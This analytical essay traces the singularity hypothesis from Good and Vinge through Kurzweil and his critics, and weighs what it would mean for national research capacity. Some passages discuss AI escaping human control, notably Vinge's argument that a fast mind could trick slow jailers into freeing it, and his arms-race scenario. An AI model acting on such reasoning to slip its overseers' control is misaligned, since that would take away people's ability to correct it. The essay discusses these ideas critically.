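# The technological singularity hypothesis and what it would mean for national research and development

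## What the hypothesis claims and what national research capacity is

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines more intelligent than humans cause change too fast for people to predict or control. According to the singularity hypothesis, machines will surpass humans at every kind of intellectual work, including designing better machines, and progress will then move at the machines' pace. Some people also conclude that once machines do science better than any scientist, a nation's researchers, laboratories and research budgets will no longer matter. An early form of that conclusion appears in a 1962 essay. Three years later, the same writer published the argument on which the hypothesis rests.

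### Von Neumann's remark and Good's argument

The best-known early use of "singularity" for a turn in human history is attributed to John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to found game theory and modern computing. The source is an obituary by his friend Stanislaw Ulam, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958). Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. His account is a one-sentence paraphrase with no date and no mention of intelligent machines. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is undefined or otherwise not well-behaved, as 1/x is at zero. Near an *essential* singularity, a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. Ulam does not say whether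 von Neumann meant the technical term or just liked the sound of it.

Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machine thinking, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas; Muehlhauser, 2012). I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, supplied an argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined an ultraintelligent machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one than any person could. That machine could in turn design a better one, and the process would repeat. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Today such a machine is usually called a superintelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds the best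 humans in virtually all intellectual work, and the process is usually called recursive self-improvement.

Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vernor Vinge included this condition when he quoted Good in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the essay that gave "singularity" its present sense. The line often circulates without the condition, as in the selection of Good's sayings on the website organism.earth.

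The opening steps of Good's argument are close to true by definition, since a machine that beats people at everything beats them at engineering. The conclusion depends mainly on machines repeatedly designing better machines. People built the first machine, so it seems fair to say that a better designer than people ought to be able to improve on it. But the argument leaves open how large each improvement would be, how long each round would take and what each round would need besides thought, such as a factory to make newly designed chips.

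A few years earlier, Good (1962) had sketched a concrete route in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. Engineers would start with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, they could match a human baby, and for a small percentage more, the baby Newton. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far cheaper successor. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He conceded that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, and in a footnote he wondered whether a brain with too many neurons would become unmanageable, as firms and countries can. He thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling, but he gave no calculation.

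### Three ideas under one name

By the 2000s "singularity" stood for several different things, and people routinely ran them together. Yudkowsky (2007), writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that works on AI risk, separated three schools of thought and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one. (He credited Vinge with coining the word. Ulam's obituary shows that it was in use earlier, though without Vinge's meaning.)

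*Accelerating change* is the idea that technological advances speed up further advances, so people who extrapolate from the pace of change in their own lifetime will underestimate future change. The strong claim adds that technological progress follows smooth, typically exponential curves, which allow fairly precise forecasts of when artificial intelligence will arrive. Yudkowsky's main example of an advocate is the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil.

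The *event horizon* view, which Yudkowsky attributes to Vinge, holds that a world with something more intelligent than humans in it would differ in kind from anything we know, because humans have been the most intelligent beings on the planet for as long as they have existed. The strong version holds that such a world is absolutely unpredictable, because you would have to be as intelligent as a superhuman mind to know what it would do. Yudkowsky gives the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, whose moves you could predict only if you played at its level.

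The *intelligence explosion* is Good's idea, and Yudkowsky lists himself among its advocates. Intelligence produces technology, and technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that, as in a nuclear chain reaction, each improvement sets off on average more than one further improvement of similar size. Machines could improve machines without causing an explosion if the average were below one. If each improvement sets off 0.9 others, the first leads to ten in all, counting itself, and the process dies out. If each sets off 1.1, the fiftieth round alone contains more than a hundred improvements.

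Yudkowsky observes that the core claims of the three schools support one another, while their strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone who extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) unchanged through the arrival of superhuman machines to 2099 denies both that the future is unpredictable and that progress would speed up once faster minds were doing the work.

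Evidence for one idea is therefore not always evidence for another. Decades of smooth growth in computing power are evidence for accelerating change, but they bear on the explosion only indirectly, by bringing forward the date at which machines might start to design machines. What happens after that depends on how much each improvement helps with the next, and past growth in chips designed by human engineers is little evidence about that. The loop could still close after decades of slow and uneven progress. As for the horizon, failed forecasts are not a sign that anything is accelerating, since people also fail to forecast wars and stock markets. The Deep Blue example is also weaker than it looks, because a spectator who could not predict the machine's next move could still have sensibly bet that it would win.

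The singularity hypothesis combines two of these ideas. It holds that an intelligence explosion would cause a loss of prediction and control. Accelerating change matters to the hypothesis mainly as a way to estimate when this would happen.

### A faster mind and a better one

The word "surpass" is also ambiguous. A machine could surpass a good scientist by having the same ideas sooner, or by having ideas that no scientist would ever reach. As for speed, Good wrote in his 1965 paper that electronic components might pulse a million times faster than the brain, although he concluded that the machine would also need to be massively parallel.

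If a copy of a competent biologist ran a million times faster than the original, it would get through a year of thinking in about 32 seconds. A cell culture that takes three months would still take three months, or 250,000 years of waiting for the machine. Experiments would be a *bottleneck*, an input that does not speed up with the others and so limits overall progress. A better mind might need fewer experiments, because it could find the one that settles a matter where an ordinary scientist would have run fifty, but it would still have to run that one.

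Speed by itself can yield a singularity in the literal mathematical sense, as the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff argued in 1985. In a simple version, computer speed doubles after every two years of design work, and the designers are programs running on the computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and since

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4,

infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Nobody in this story gets any cleverer. The result depends entirely on design being the only thing that takes time. Add a fixed three months in a factory to every round, and the infinite point disappears: the doublings settle down to one every three months or so. That would still be astonishingly fast, but it is ordinary exponential growth.

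### What a country's research capacity consists of

National research capacity is the researchers, money, laboratories, instruments, data and institutions a country uses to produce and apply new knowledge. *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026), from the federal National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), estimates that research and development in the United States totaled $993 billion in 2024, counting all sources of funding. About $145 billion of that went to basic research, $180 billion to applied research and $668 billion to experimental development, which turns knowledge into products and processes.

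Business funded 75% of this trillion dollars and the federal government 19%, according to the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026). Federal funding has hardly grown in real terms, from $142 billion in 2009 to $148 billion in 2024 in 2017 dollars, according to NCSES. The Board estimates that China overtook the United States in 2024 as the largest performer of research. After adjustment for international comparison, China's total was $1.028 trillion and the United States' was $1.009 trillion, out of a world total of $3.48 trillion.

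National research capacity also includes facilities that money cannot buy quickly. The Department of Energy has 17 National Laboratories, which grew out of the government's research effort in the Second World War. Many of their instruments and facilities exist nowhere else in the world. The laboratories are also the base for the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to apply AI to science. According to the Department of Energy's *Office of Science National Laboratories*, the department's Office of Science oversees ten of them, ranging from the single-purpose Fermilab to broad institutions such as Argonne. The laboratories' stated purposes include scientific discovery, new industries, national security and training the next generation of scientists, according to the National Labs' *Our Labs*.

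The textbook reason for states to fund research is that markets underfund it. One inventor's idea gives other inventors ideas, an effect that economists call a spillover, and the firm that paid for the first idea cannot charge for the rest. Firms therefore spend less on research than it is worth to society, and least of all on research that is far from a product. This is consistent with figures from the National Science Board, which reports that basic research made up 6% of American business research in 2023, against 24% of federal research commitments in fiscal 2024. But American business spends so much on research overall that its 6% helps to cover about a third of the country's basic research.

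States also pay to train researchers. The federal government supported a quarter of American doctoral students in science, engineering and health in 2024, by the Board's count, and those students take their training into their later work. States also fund research for security. Half of the $194 billion that the federal government committed to research in fiscal 2024 came from the Department of Defense.

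The remaining reason is less obvious and matters more for what superhuman AI would change. *Absorptive capacity* is the ability to recognise, understand and apply knowledge produced elsewhere, and it depends on doing research oneself. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, who made the term familiar around 1990, were writing about firms. A company with working chemists can tell which new result in chemistry is important and can reproduce it, while a company without them may not notice it. The idea extends naturally to countries. Even the United States performs only 29% of the world's research, so most new knowledge reaches it from abroad, and for a small country nearly all of it does. On this view, a national laboratory that never made a major discovery could still be worth having because it employs people who understand other people's discoveries. It is less clear whether this would hold if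 the discoveries came from a machine that could also explain them.

### The irrelevance claim

In a 1962 essay, Good expected that machines would take on the hardest problems of science, that medicine would make "giant strides every month", and that human scientists might "take a back seat". A stronger thesis, called here the *irrelevance claim*, is that superhuman AI would make existing national research capacity almost irrelevant. It needs four premises, which are this report's reconstruction rather than a formula taken from Good or any other writer.

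1. Machines will match human researchers.
2. Feedback, as AI systems improve AI systems, will then carry the machines far beyond human researchers.
3. The machines' work will replace human scientists and existing laboratories, and not merely aid them.
4. Whoever holds the machines will gain a lead that no other country's research can offset.

Premises 1 and 2 make up the singularity hypothesis, but they are separate claims. In a survey of the arguments, Muehlhauser (2012) assesses whether human-level AI will arrive and whether an explosion would follow as two different questions. Premises 3 and 4 are further claims, and either can fail even if the hypothesis is true. A superintelligence that needed particle beams, patients and field stations to test its ideas might make existing laboratories more valuable. A country that held such a machine might see the machine's results published, sold,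 stolen or matched within a year.

Good did not accept the fourth premise. He wanted a single machine under the control of the United Nations, and he supposed that if America and Russia each built one, the two machines would decide to connect to each other. In a note printed with Good's essay, the editor cast doubt on the third premise. The editor wrote that even a very good artificial intelligence might fail to solve some problems for a long time, and that human scientists might keep an advantage where the clues come from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language.

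A claim that depends on four premises is also less likely to be true than any one of them. Muehlhauser makes the general point that detailed stories about the future become improbable as they add steps, even if each step is probable. If, for illustration, each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all four being true would be about 41%. However, millions of cheap copies of a machine no better than a good human researcher might push many scientists out of work even without an intelligence explosion. Doubts about the second premise therefore give those scientists only limited reassurance about their jobs.

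The meaning of "existing" capacity is also unclear. American businesses spent $65 billion on AI research in 2023, according to the National Science Board, and that money is part of the national total. If one of those companies built a superhuman research machine, the machine would itself be a product of national research capacity. The claim could then apply only to the rest of the country's research and to that of other countries.

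## Vinge's essay of 1993 and its first critics

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. His list of publications, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, identifies a 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as his first published attempt to describe the singularity. The version people still cite is *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which he presented in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. In it, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

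Vinge took the idea of runaway machine intelligence from Good but thought Good had not pursued its disturbing consequences. He wrote that the kind of machine Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

### Four routes and one trend

Vinge saw four ways to reach superhuman intelligence. Someone could build a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network, together with its users, could "wake up" as a single entity. A person and a computer could become so closely linked that the pair would count as superhuman. Biologists could also improve the human brain directly. He took the number of routes as a reason for confidence. But the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, so if hardware stopped improving, all three would probably stall.

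He also based his date largely on hardware, which had improved along a steady curve for decades. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Such a curve can at best be used to predict when a machine will have as much computing power as a brain, and Vinge knew that the machine would also need the right software. He expected many false starts in writing it, so self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. He had no way to estimate how long the software would take.

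### Moravec's estimate of a brain

Using the trend requires an estimate of how much computing a brain does. The best-known estimate came from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University whose 1988 book Vinge cited. A later version, in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998), starts from the retina.

About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each one reports edges or movement in its own patch of the image, roughly ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions to make one such detection, so matching the retina takes

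1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 1 billion instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The whole brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying gives 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second.

The weak step is the multiplication by 100,000. It assumes that brain tissue in general does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina, and that programs could reproduce its work as efficiently as they reproduce the retina's. Engineers can write an efficient program for edge detection because they know what the retina does, but they had no such knowledge of most of the brain. Moravec elsewhere called the step a risky extrapolation.

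The estimate also depends on what you scale by. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, a look back at his forecasts, Moravec recalled starting from the same billion operations for the retina but scaling up by the number of neurons, which gave 10 trillion for the brain, a tenth of the later figure. The Foresight Institute's *early retirement how soon* quotes another version of his estimate, which scales by weight. The brain is about 75,000 times heavier than the retina's 0.02 grams of circuitry, which gives 75 million MIPS.

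If computing power doubles every eighteen months, it grows tenfold in about five years, so a tenfold disagreement moves the date by only about five years. Vinge described a workshop in 1992 at which most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. But a minority suspected that single neurons compute much more than is generally believed, in which case the hardware might fall short by as much as ten orders of magnitude. Even that gap would close in about fifty years if the doublings continued.

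Vinge worried that hardware gains would not continue. If the minority was right, or if machines cannot think at all, he expected hardware curves to begin levelling off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. They would have some very powerful hardware but no runaway growth in intelligence. He thought people would probably see this as a golden age, and that it would also be the end of progress.

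It was unusual and useful for an advocate like Vinge to name a sign that he was wrong, but the sign is not conclusive. Hardware could level off because factories became too expensive, which would be little evidence about whether machines can think. It could also keep improving while nobody learned how to make a machine think. Alexander Chislenko, who commented on Vinge's essay in 1998, pointed out that if you can model a small insect today and get a million times the computing power later, you will only have a lot of very fast insects.

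Moravec (1998) answered that software follows hardware. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, he argued that AI programs tend to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster machines, and predicted brain-equivalent hardware in cheap computers in the 2020s. For example, AI researchers had worked with about 1 MIPS until around 1990, and once they had 100 MIPS, robots began to drive long distances at speed. This is decent evidence for tasks like vision, which plainly lacked computing power, but weaker evidence about research, where it was less clear what a program should compute.

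### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge expected sudden change by analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests a new design through the survival of real animals. People can solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can simulate the outcome in their heads before acting. Vinge argued that if machines ran such simulations much faster, the new era would differ from the human past as radically as humans differ from the lower animals. Progress would include creating even more intelligent entities, on a still shorter time scale.

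The analogy works best where the rules are already known. An engineer can simulate a bridge because other people have measured how steel bends. Experiments would still limit the pace of research on a new drug.

Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhumanity. *Weak superhumanity* is a mind like ours running faster. He thought this would already be enough to defeat confinement. If you were locked in your house and your jailers thought a million times more slowly than you, he argued, then over several years of your own time you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. *Strong superhumanity* is a better kind of mind, which Vinge admitted was hard to describe. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight.

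A country's scientists could in principle check the work of a weakly superhuman machine, because it would reason as people do, though they might fall hopelessly behind. They might not be able to follow a strongly superhuman machine's argument at all. *The Coming Technological Singularity* treats the strong kind as the better guide to what would come after, but its most concrete argument, about the jailers, needs only the weak kind.

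### Why Vinge thought no government could stop it

Vinge wrote that if a singularity was possible, it would happen, even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. He argued that each advance in automation brings a competitive advantage, "economic, military, even artistic", so a law against it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He used the same reasoning against building safety rules into the machines. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less capable, and competitors would choose the dangerous version.

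Vinge held a similar view in 2008. In *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Orban (2024) recalls an interview that year in which he and Vinge agreed that trying to suppress research might only drive it somewhere harder to control.

This is an early form of the claim about national competition. It is strongest against a country that acts alone, which would give up the advantage and gain little safety. But if every country able to build the machines enforced a ban, there might be no "someone else". Vinge assumed without argument that such an agreement would fail. He also did not discuss how expensive the machines would be or how easily inspectors could find them, though much would depend on both.

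The argument also explains why countries would race, but not how much the winner would gain. If the loser had the same technology a year later, the winner's advantage would last a year. Elsewhere in the essay, Vinge remarked that in the modern world losers take on the winners' tricks.

### Teams of people and computers

Since he thought the singularity was unavoidable, Vinge looked for a version that people could take part in. He proposed *intelligence amplification*, which meant using computers to make people more capable instead of building a separate mind. He thought this was very likely easier, because the hardest problems are already solved in humans. He thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test.

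*The Coming Technological Singularity* recommends a list of projects, many of which an ordinary computer science department could have started in 1993:

- programs for hard search problems in which a person steers by intuition, with displays designed to help
- chess tournaments that admit teams of humans and computers
- decision-support software that takes guidance from its user as well as giving it
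- network tools that make a group more effective than its members are separately
- use of the whole Internet as a combined human and machine tool, which Vinge thought might reach the singularity before anything else

In the longer term, he wanted work on connecting nerves to chips. He thought that even 100 bits per second into or out of the brain would greatly help stroke victims. He also proposed giving the developing brains of animal embryos access to simulated neural structures.

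Vinge did not call for less AI research. He had hoped to find that intelligence amplification was clearly safer, but was sure only that it might give people more options. One of his reviewers said that amplified individuals would form a rather sinister elite.

On this route, the superhuman researcher is partly human, so machines would not simply replace a country's scientists. The superhuman teams would come from universities and their staff. However, the humans might not keep contributing as the machines improved, and the essay contains no argument that they would.

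### The discussion of 1998

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to organise a proper examination of the idea. He invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did (Hanson, 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Good and Moravec were among those who did not. Vinge replied to each comment, and for two weeks in September anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians email list, a forum on future technology.

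Many of the complaints were about what Vinge was claiming. The philosopher Nick Bostrom found three separate claims: that superintelligence will arrive, that progress will become extremely fast, and that nobody can predict what follows. It was unclear whether the first two without the third would count as a singularity. Bostrom particularly disliked the third claim, because people who could foresee nothing would have no reason to try to influence what happened. Michael Nielsen, a quantum theorist, added that prediction does not require certainty. Nobody knew that Bill Clinton would win the 1996 election, but it was reasonable to think it very likely. Physics would also still limit what a superintelligence could do.

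Vinge narrowed his position to two points: superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and the progress it made would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. His position did not require anything to become infinite, and he agreed that suggesting otherwise was probably the greatest weakness of the word "singularity". He still intuitively favoured the stronger view that superhuman minds would be unknowable, but admitted that he had no decisive argument for it.

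Hal Finney took a sensible middle position in the mailing list posts of Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). He suggested that people might predict a few simple things about superhuman minds without understanding them. A butterfly has no idea what a human is thinking, but it does fairly well by treating humans as large animals and flying away.

### Why it should be sudden

The more serious objection was to the speed of the change Vinge predicted. Max More, another of the commentators, had no doubt that machines would reach human level, but he saw no reason for them to move quickly beyond it and expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He noted that human cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not managed to build anything smarter. Very fast minds would also still have to wait for experiments, money and other people's cooperation.

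Hanson raised the same doubt on economic grounds. He argued that people make the easiest improvements first. Computers had made engineers much more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because the design work had become harder too. He also argued that cheaper thinking would raise the level of output once but need not raise its growth rate. That holds if thinking is one cost among many, but it is less convincing if the thinking goes into research, because the first gain could then help to produce the next.

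When critics asked why change would be so fast, Vinge repeated the analogy with evolution. In *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) took this to mean that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors doing the thinking, and gave two counterexamples. Progress had accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and computers had then become vastly faster over a century without much effect on the pace of progress. Finney replied that computers might still add too little to the world's total thinking for the effect to show. The reply was fair, but it also meant that evidence from 1998 could not confirm Vinge's view.

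In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) argued that people's reluctance to wait for returns on their investments keeps growth slow, but that the world economy might switch to a much faster growth mode in about a century and a half.

Vinge criticized his own idea better than some of his opponents did. He suggested a "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware. If making hardware a thousand times better improved software by one step, another thousandfold improvement would add only one more step of the same size. He did not claim that this was true, and he conceded that he had no measure of software effectiveness. He would bet on the Counterpoint if programmers kept engineering large systems deterministically, but he thought a singularity was likely if they turned to non-deterministic methods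 more like biology. Neural networks, which developers train instead of writing out rule by rule, look much more like the second case. In mid-September he ranked a very sudden takeoff as the most likely outcome, followed by no singularity at all because of unmanageable software complexity.

### Four years to infinity

Hanson thought Yudkowsky's 1996 essay *Staring Into the Singularity* came closest to a coherent argument for an explosion. Like Solomonoff's 1985 argument, it adds up a series of time intervals, each half as long as the last. In the essay's scenario, computers progress at the old rate until they match human brains in about 2035, then take over making computers faster. Successive doublings of computing power take two years, one year, six months and so on, so computing power becomes infinite after four years.

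The finite sum comes from assuming that every doubling takes the same amount of thinking. Suppose instead that each doubling takes *h* times as much thinking as the one before. The computers think twice as fast each time, so each doubling takes *h*/2 times as long as the last, and the total is

2 + 2(*h*/2) + 2(*h*/2)² + … = 4/(2 − *h*) years, if *h* is less than 2.

With *h* = 1 this is Yudkowsky's four years. With *h* = 1.5 it is eight. At *h* = 2 the sum is infinite: each doubling takes two years for ever, and progress is merely exponential. Above 2 it slows down. (Economists later replaced this simple halving with more realistic growth models.)

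Hanson disputed the assumption on historical grounds. He believed that the time computers took to double in speed had not shrunk in proportion to the number of people working on them, and he doubted that twice as many researchers would halve it. If he was right, *h* was above 1, but it would have been as high as 2 only if design effort had doubled with every doubling of speed. Hanson asked whether anyone had figures, and none of the published replies supplied any.

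Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the sum as an illustration and that it was not plausible if taken literally. His point was that once technology improves the minds that create technology, the rate of progress depends on how far technology has already advanced. Damien Sullivan objected that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, and the result had been exponential growth without an explosion. But people were still part of that loop, and they were not getting faster.

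Yudkowsky also claimed, in the posts by Finney and colleagues, that he could build a superhuman intelligence within five years if he had as much computing power as a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He gave his own judgement as evidence.

By then Hanson had given up on getting a definite argument from Vinge, who had restated his two points and said that the change might come suddenly, slowly or not at all. On 11 September Hanson quoted Yudkowsky, who agreed with Vinge's view but thought it needed a specific model with assumptions that people could challenge. A week later Hanson asked why he could find no coherent published analysis of a strong singularity if so many technologists agreed about it.

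### Arms races and the size of a leader

Vinge went further on competition between countries in the 1998 discussion than in his 1993 essay. He imagined two states with military superintelligence programmes, each convinced that the first to succeed would win for good. Each would spy on the other with better and better technology, and in the final hours both would take enormous risks. He thought the result might be a real extinction event. The scenario requires only that both governments believe a lead would be decisive, even if they are wrong.

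Anders Sandberg, who had commented on the essay, doubted that any one group could get so far ahead. The first group to have a dominant technology would have to be unstoppable by any other means, able to detect rival projects, far enough ahead to prevent them, and willing to use its power against desperate opponents. The United States had not managed this with nuclear weapons. Superintelligence would also come after a long history of research, prototypes and competing teams. Sandberg added that advanced technology draws on so many specialities that a small group cannot lead in all of them. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing by itself was somewhere between the population of a small nation and the whole world economy. This is a good argument for broad national research capacity as long as the specialists are people, but it would be much weaker if copies of one machine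 could fill every speciality.

Vinge expected geography to matter less. In the past, places that were behind could sometimes adopt the newest systems more easily than rich places that had already paid for older ones. He doubted that this would make much difference in future, because new technology would be so superior and easy to install that even places with huge investments in old systems would be forced to switch. The gap between rich and poor might run between city blocks instead of countries. Growth had always depended on scarce scientists and engineers, and Vinge thought one sign of a developing singularity would be that the most effective research organisations no longer had crippling shortages of them. Budget cuts can also end a shortage, so this would be evidence of a singularity only if research output kept rising at the same time.

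## Kurzweil's trend lines and the dispute over them, 1999 to 2012

The 1998 discussion of Vinge's essay ended with Hanson still asking for figures. Ray Kurzweil, whose companies made text-reading and speech-recognition software, had many. In books published in 1999 and 2005, and in a long essay between them, he argued that accelerating change leads to a singularity. Much of the public argument over the next decade was about his charts.

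### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that feedback makes technological progress speed up exponentially. He treats technology as an evolutionary process, which uses the methods it produced at one stage to build the next. Engineers, for example, use each generation of computers to design the next one. A second feedback loop adds to this effect, because people invest more money in a technology as it becomes more cost-effective.

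Kurzweil's main evidence was a chart of how much calculating speed $1,000 would buy, based on 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. By his estimate, that speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, the only one of the five that Moore's law covers.

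Each technology follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Under Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, another technology takes over when one levels off, so computing as a whole keeps climbing. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to come next.

He then extended the law to all technology, with charts for computer memory, communications and the number of Internet hosts. He estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade and assumed that the doubling would speed up, so that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. A steady doubling every decade would give about 15,000. This claim is much weaker than the one about computing, because progress has no unit of measurement that anyone can check, as they can check how many calculations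 $1,000 buys.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) fitted the law into a history of the universe in six epochs. The first is physics and chemistry, and in the last the universe "wakes up". His best-known dates are 2029 for AI that can do everything a person can and 2045 for the singularity, as *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) notes.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Good and Vinge expected something new to happen once machines took over the design of machines. In Kurzweil's account, the feedback has been running since life began, and people remain part of it by merging with their technology. He wrote that growth would look infinite to people living through it, but that mathematically there would be "no discontinuity, no rupture", so his singularity is not one in the mathematical sense.

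Exponential growth never reaches infinity. *Hyperbolic* growth does, and at a definite date. Here are two quantities that both start at 1 and both reach 2 after five years:

| Year | Exponential (doubles every 5 years) | Hyperbolic (10 ÷ (10 − year)) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 3.5 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 3.9 | 100 |
| 9.99 | 4.0 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 4 | infinite |
| 50 | 1,024 | – |

The "knee" of an exponential, where the curve seems to turn sharply upwards, also depends on the range of years plotted and is not a property of the curve itself. If you plot the middle column up to year 50, the line looks flat at first and seems to take off around year 35, when it passes an eighth of the chart's height. If you plot it up to year 100, it seems to take off around year 85.

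Kurzweil's own equations show what separates the two kinds of growth. In his simplest model, computing power is proportional to accumulated knowledge *W*, and computers add to knowledge in proportion to their power. So d*W*/d*t* = *kW*, which is exponential growth. He then lets spending on computers grow exponentially too, at a rate *g*:

d*W*/d*t* = *k*e^(*gt*)*W*, so *W* = *W*₀ exp[(*k*/*g*)(e^(*gt*) − 1)].

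This is a double exponential, an exponential whose growth rate also grows exponentially. It grows extremely fast but is finite at every date. (The solution printed in the essay instead has time squared in the exponent, so it grows more slowly than the equations imply.)

In this model, the growth rate of spending does not depend on the computers. If instead the computers are the researchers, and doubling knowledge doubles both their number and the output of each one, then d*W*/d*t* is proportional to *W*² and growth is hyperbolic, as with the shrinking intervals in Yudkowsky's 1996 essay. The trend lines cover only the years when people did the research, so they cannot show whether there will be an explosion.

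### S-curves and their ceilings

A journal asked Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecasting consultant, to review Kurzweil's 2005 book. In *The Singularity Myth* (2005), he accused Kurzweil of "para-science", and he developed the case in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012). He argued that nothing grows exponentially for long. Natural growth is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth still to come, which produces an S-curve. Early on, an S-curve looks like an exponential. By the time it reaches 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is 15% higher and the difference is easy to see.

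To estimate how much growth was left, Modis looked for the level at which a growing quantity starts to seriously affect society. He put it at 7% of the final ceiling for American oil production, 8% for world population and about 12% for Moore's law. The ceiling would then be at most 14 times that level, which he thought far too little for a singularity.

The general point about S-curves is right, but the estimate of the ceiling is weak. At 1% of the ceiling, an S-curve differs from an exponential by only 1%, so no one can locate the ceiling from early data. For Moore's law, Modis based the ceiling on the industry's expectation of about three more doublings, an eightfold increase at most. Intel's Poulson processor of 2012, which he cited as a sign of the slowdown, had 3.1 billion transistors. Apple's M3 Max of 2023 had 92 billion, about 30 times as many, although it includes a graphics processor.

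In a reply printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil said that he had already made the same point about S-curves and that Modis had tested the wrong things. He objected that car accidents, AIDS deaths and gross domestic product (GDP) are not information technologies, and that the number of transistors on a chip belongs to one technology, whereas his law is about calculations per second per dollar. Modis answered that a series of S-curves is usually part of one larger S-curve. Italy's railways, for example, grew in three waves and then stopped growing.

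Kurzweil won the narrower argument, since a limit on one kind of chip does not limit computing as a whole, but he did so by reducing the scope of his claim. In 2001 he applied the law to "all of technology", and one of his examples was the growth of Internet hosts. His 2005 book also had a chart of American GDP, which Modis showed fits an S-curve better than an exponential, though some of that improvement is due to the S-curve's extra adjustable parameter. If the law covers only measures that have grown exponentially, it has little bearing on medicine or energy.

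Kurzweil accepted that physics sets a ceiling, but he calculated that computing could still improve trillions of times before reaching it. In a short comment on the same chapter, Vinge said the critical question was how much computing and software superhuman intelligence needs, and whether progress would reach that level. Even a ceiling just above that level would allow superhuman machines, but no curve in the exchange shows where the level is.

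### The charts of milestones

Kurzweil's most famous chart plots major events, from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present, meaning the gaps between events get shorter.

The biologist PZ Myers complained in 2009 that Kurzweil had chosen the events arbitrarily. Kurzweil's 2005 book already contained an answer of sorts, a second chart that combined 15 lists from different sources and showed much the same line. But Modis, who had collected the data for his own work, wrote that only 12 of the 15 lists were independent. One consisted of his own guesses, another had arrived without dates and he had supplied them, and a third was a class assignment that a biology professor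 had posted online.

Even 15 independent lists could share a bias, because people remember the recent past better. A list-maker in 2005 would include the web and the personal computer, but might reduce several thousand years of prehistory to "agriculture". Modis acknowledged this possible bias in his own data, and said that someone had told him to add Facebook because it was as important as the Internet. The 15 lists therefore show that Kurzweil did not invent the pattern, but they do not answer Myers's criticism, because the pattern could still come from how people remember history.

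Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, made a different objection in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published in The Technium in 2006. The original chart stopped about 30 years before the present, and when the journalist Kevin Drum extended the line, it reached the singularity immediately. Kelly argued that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and found that the singularity was happening then. The chart cannot supply a date because it measures time backwards from whenever someone draws it, and an event two million years ago looks equally far from 1800 and from 2045.

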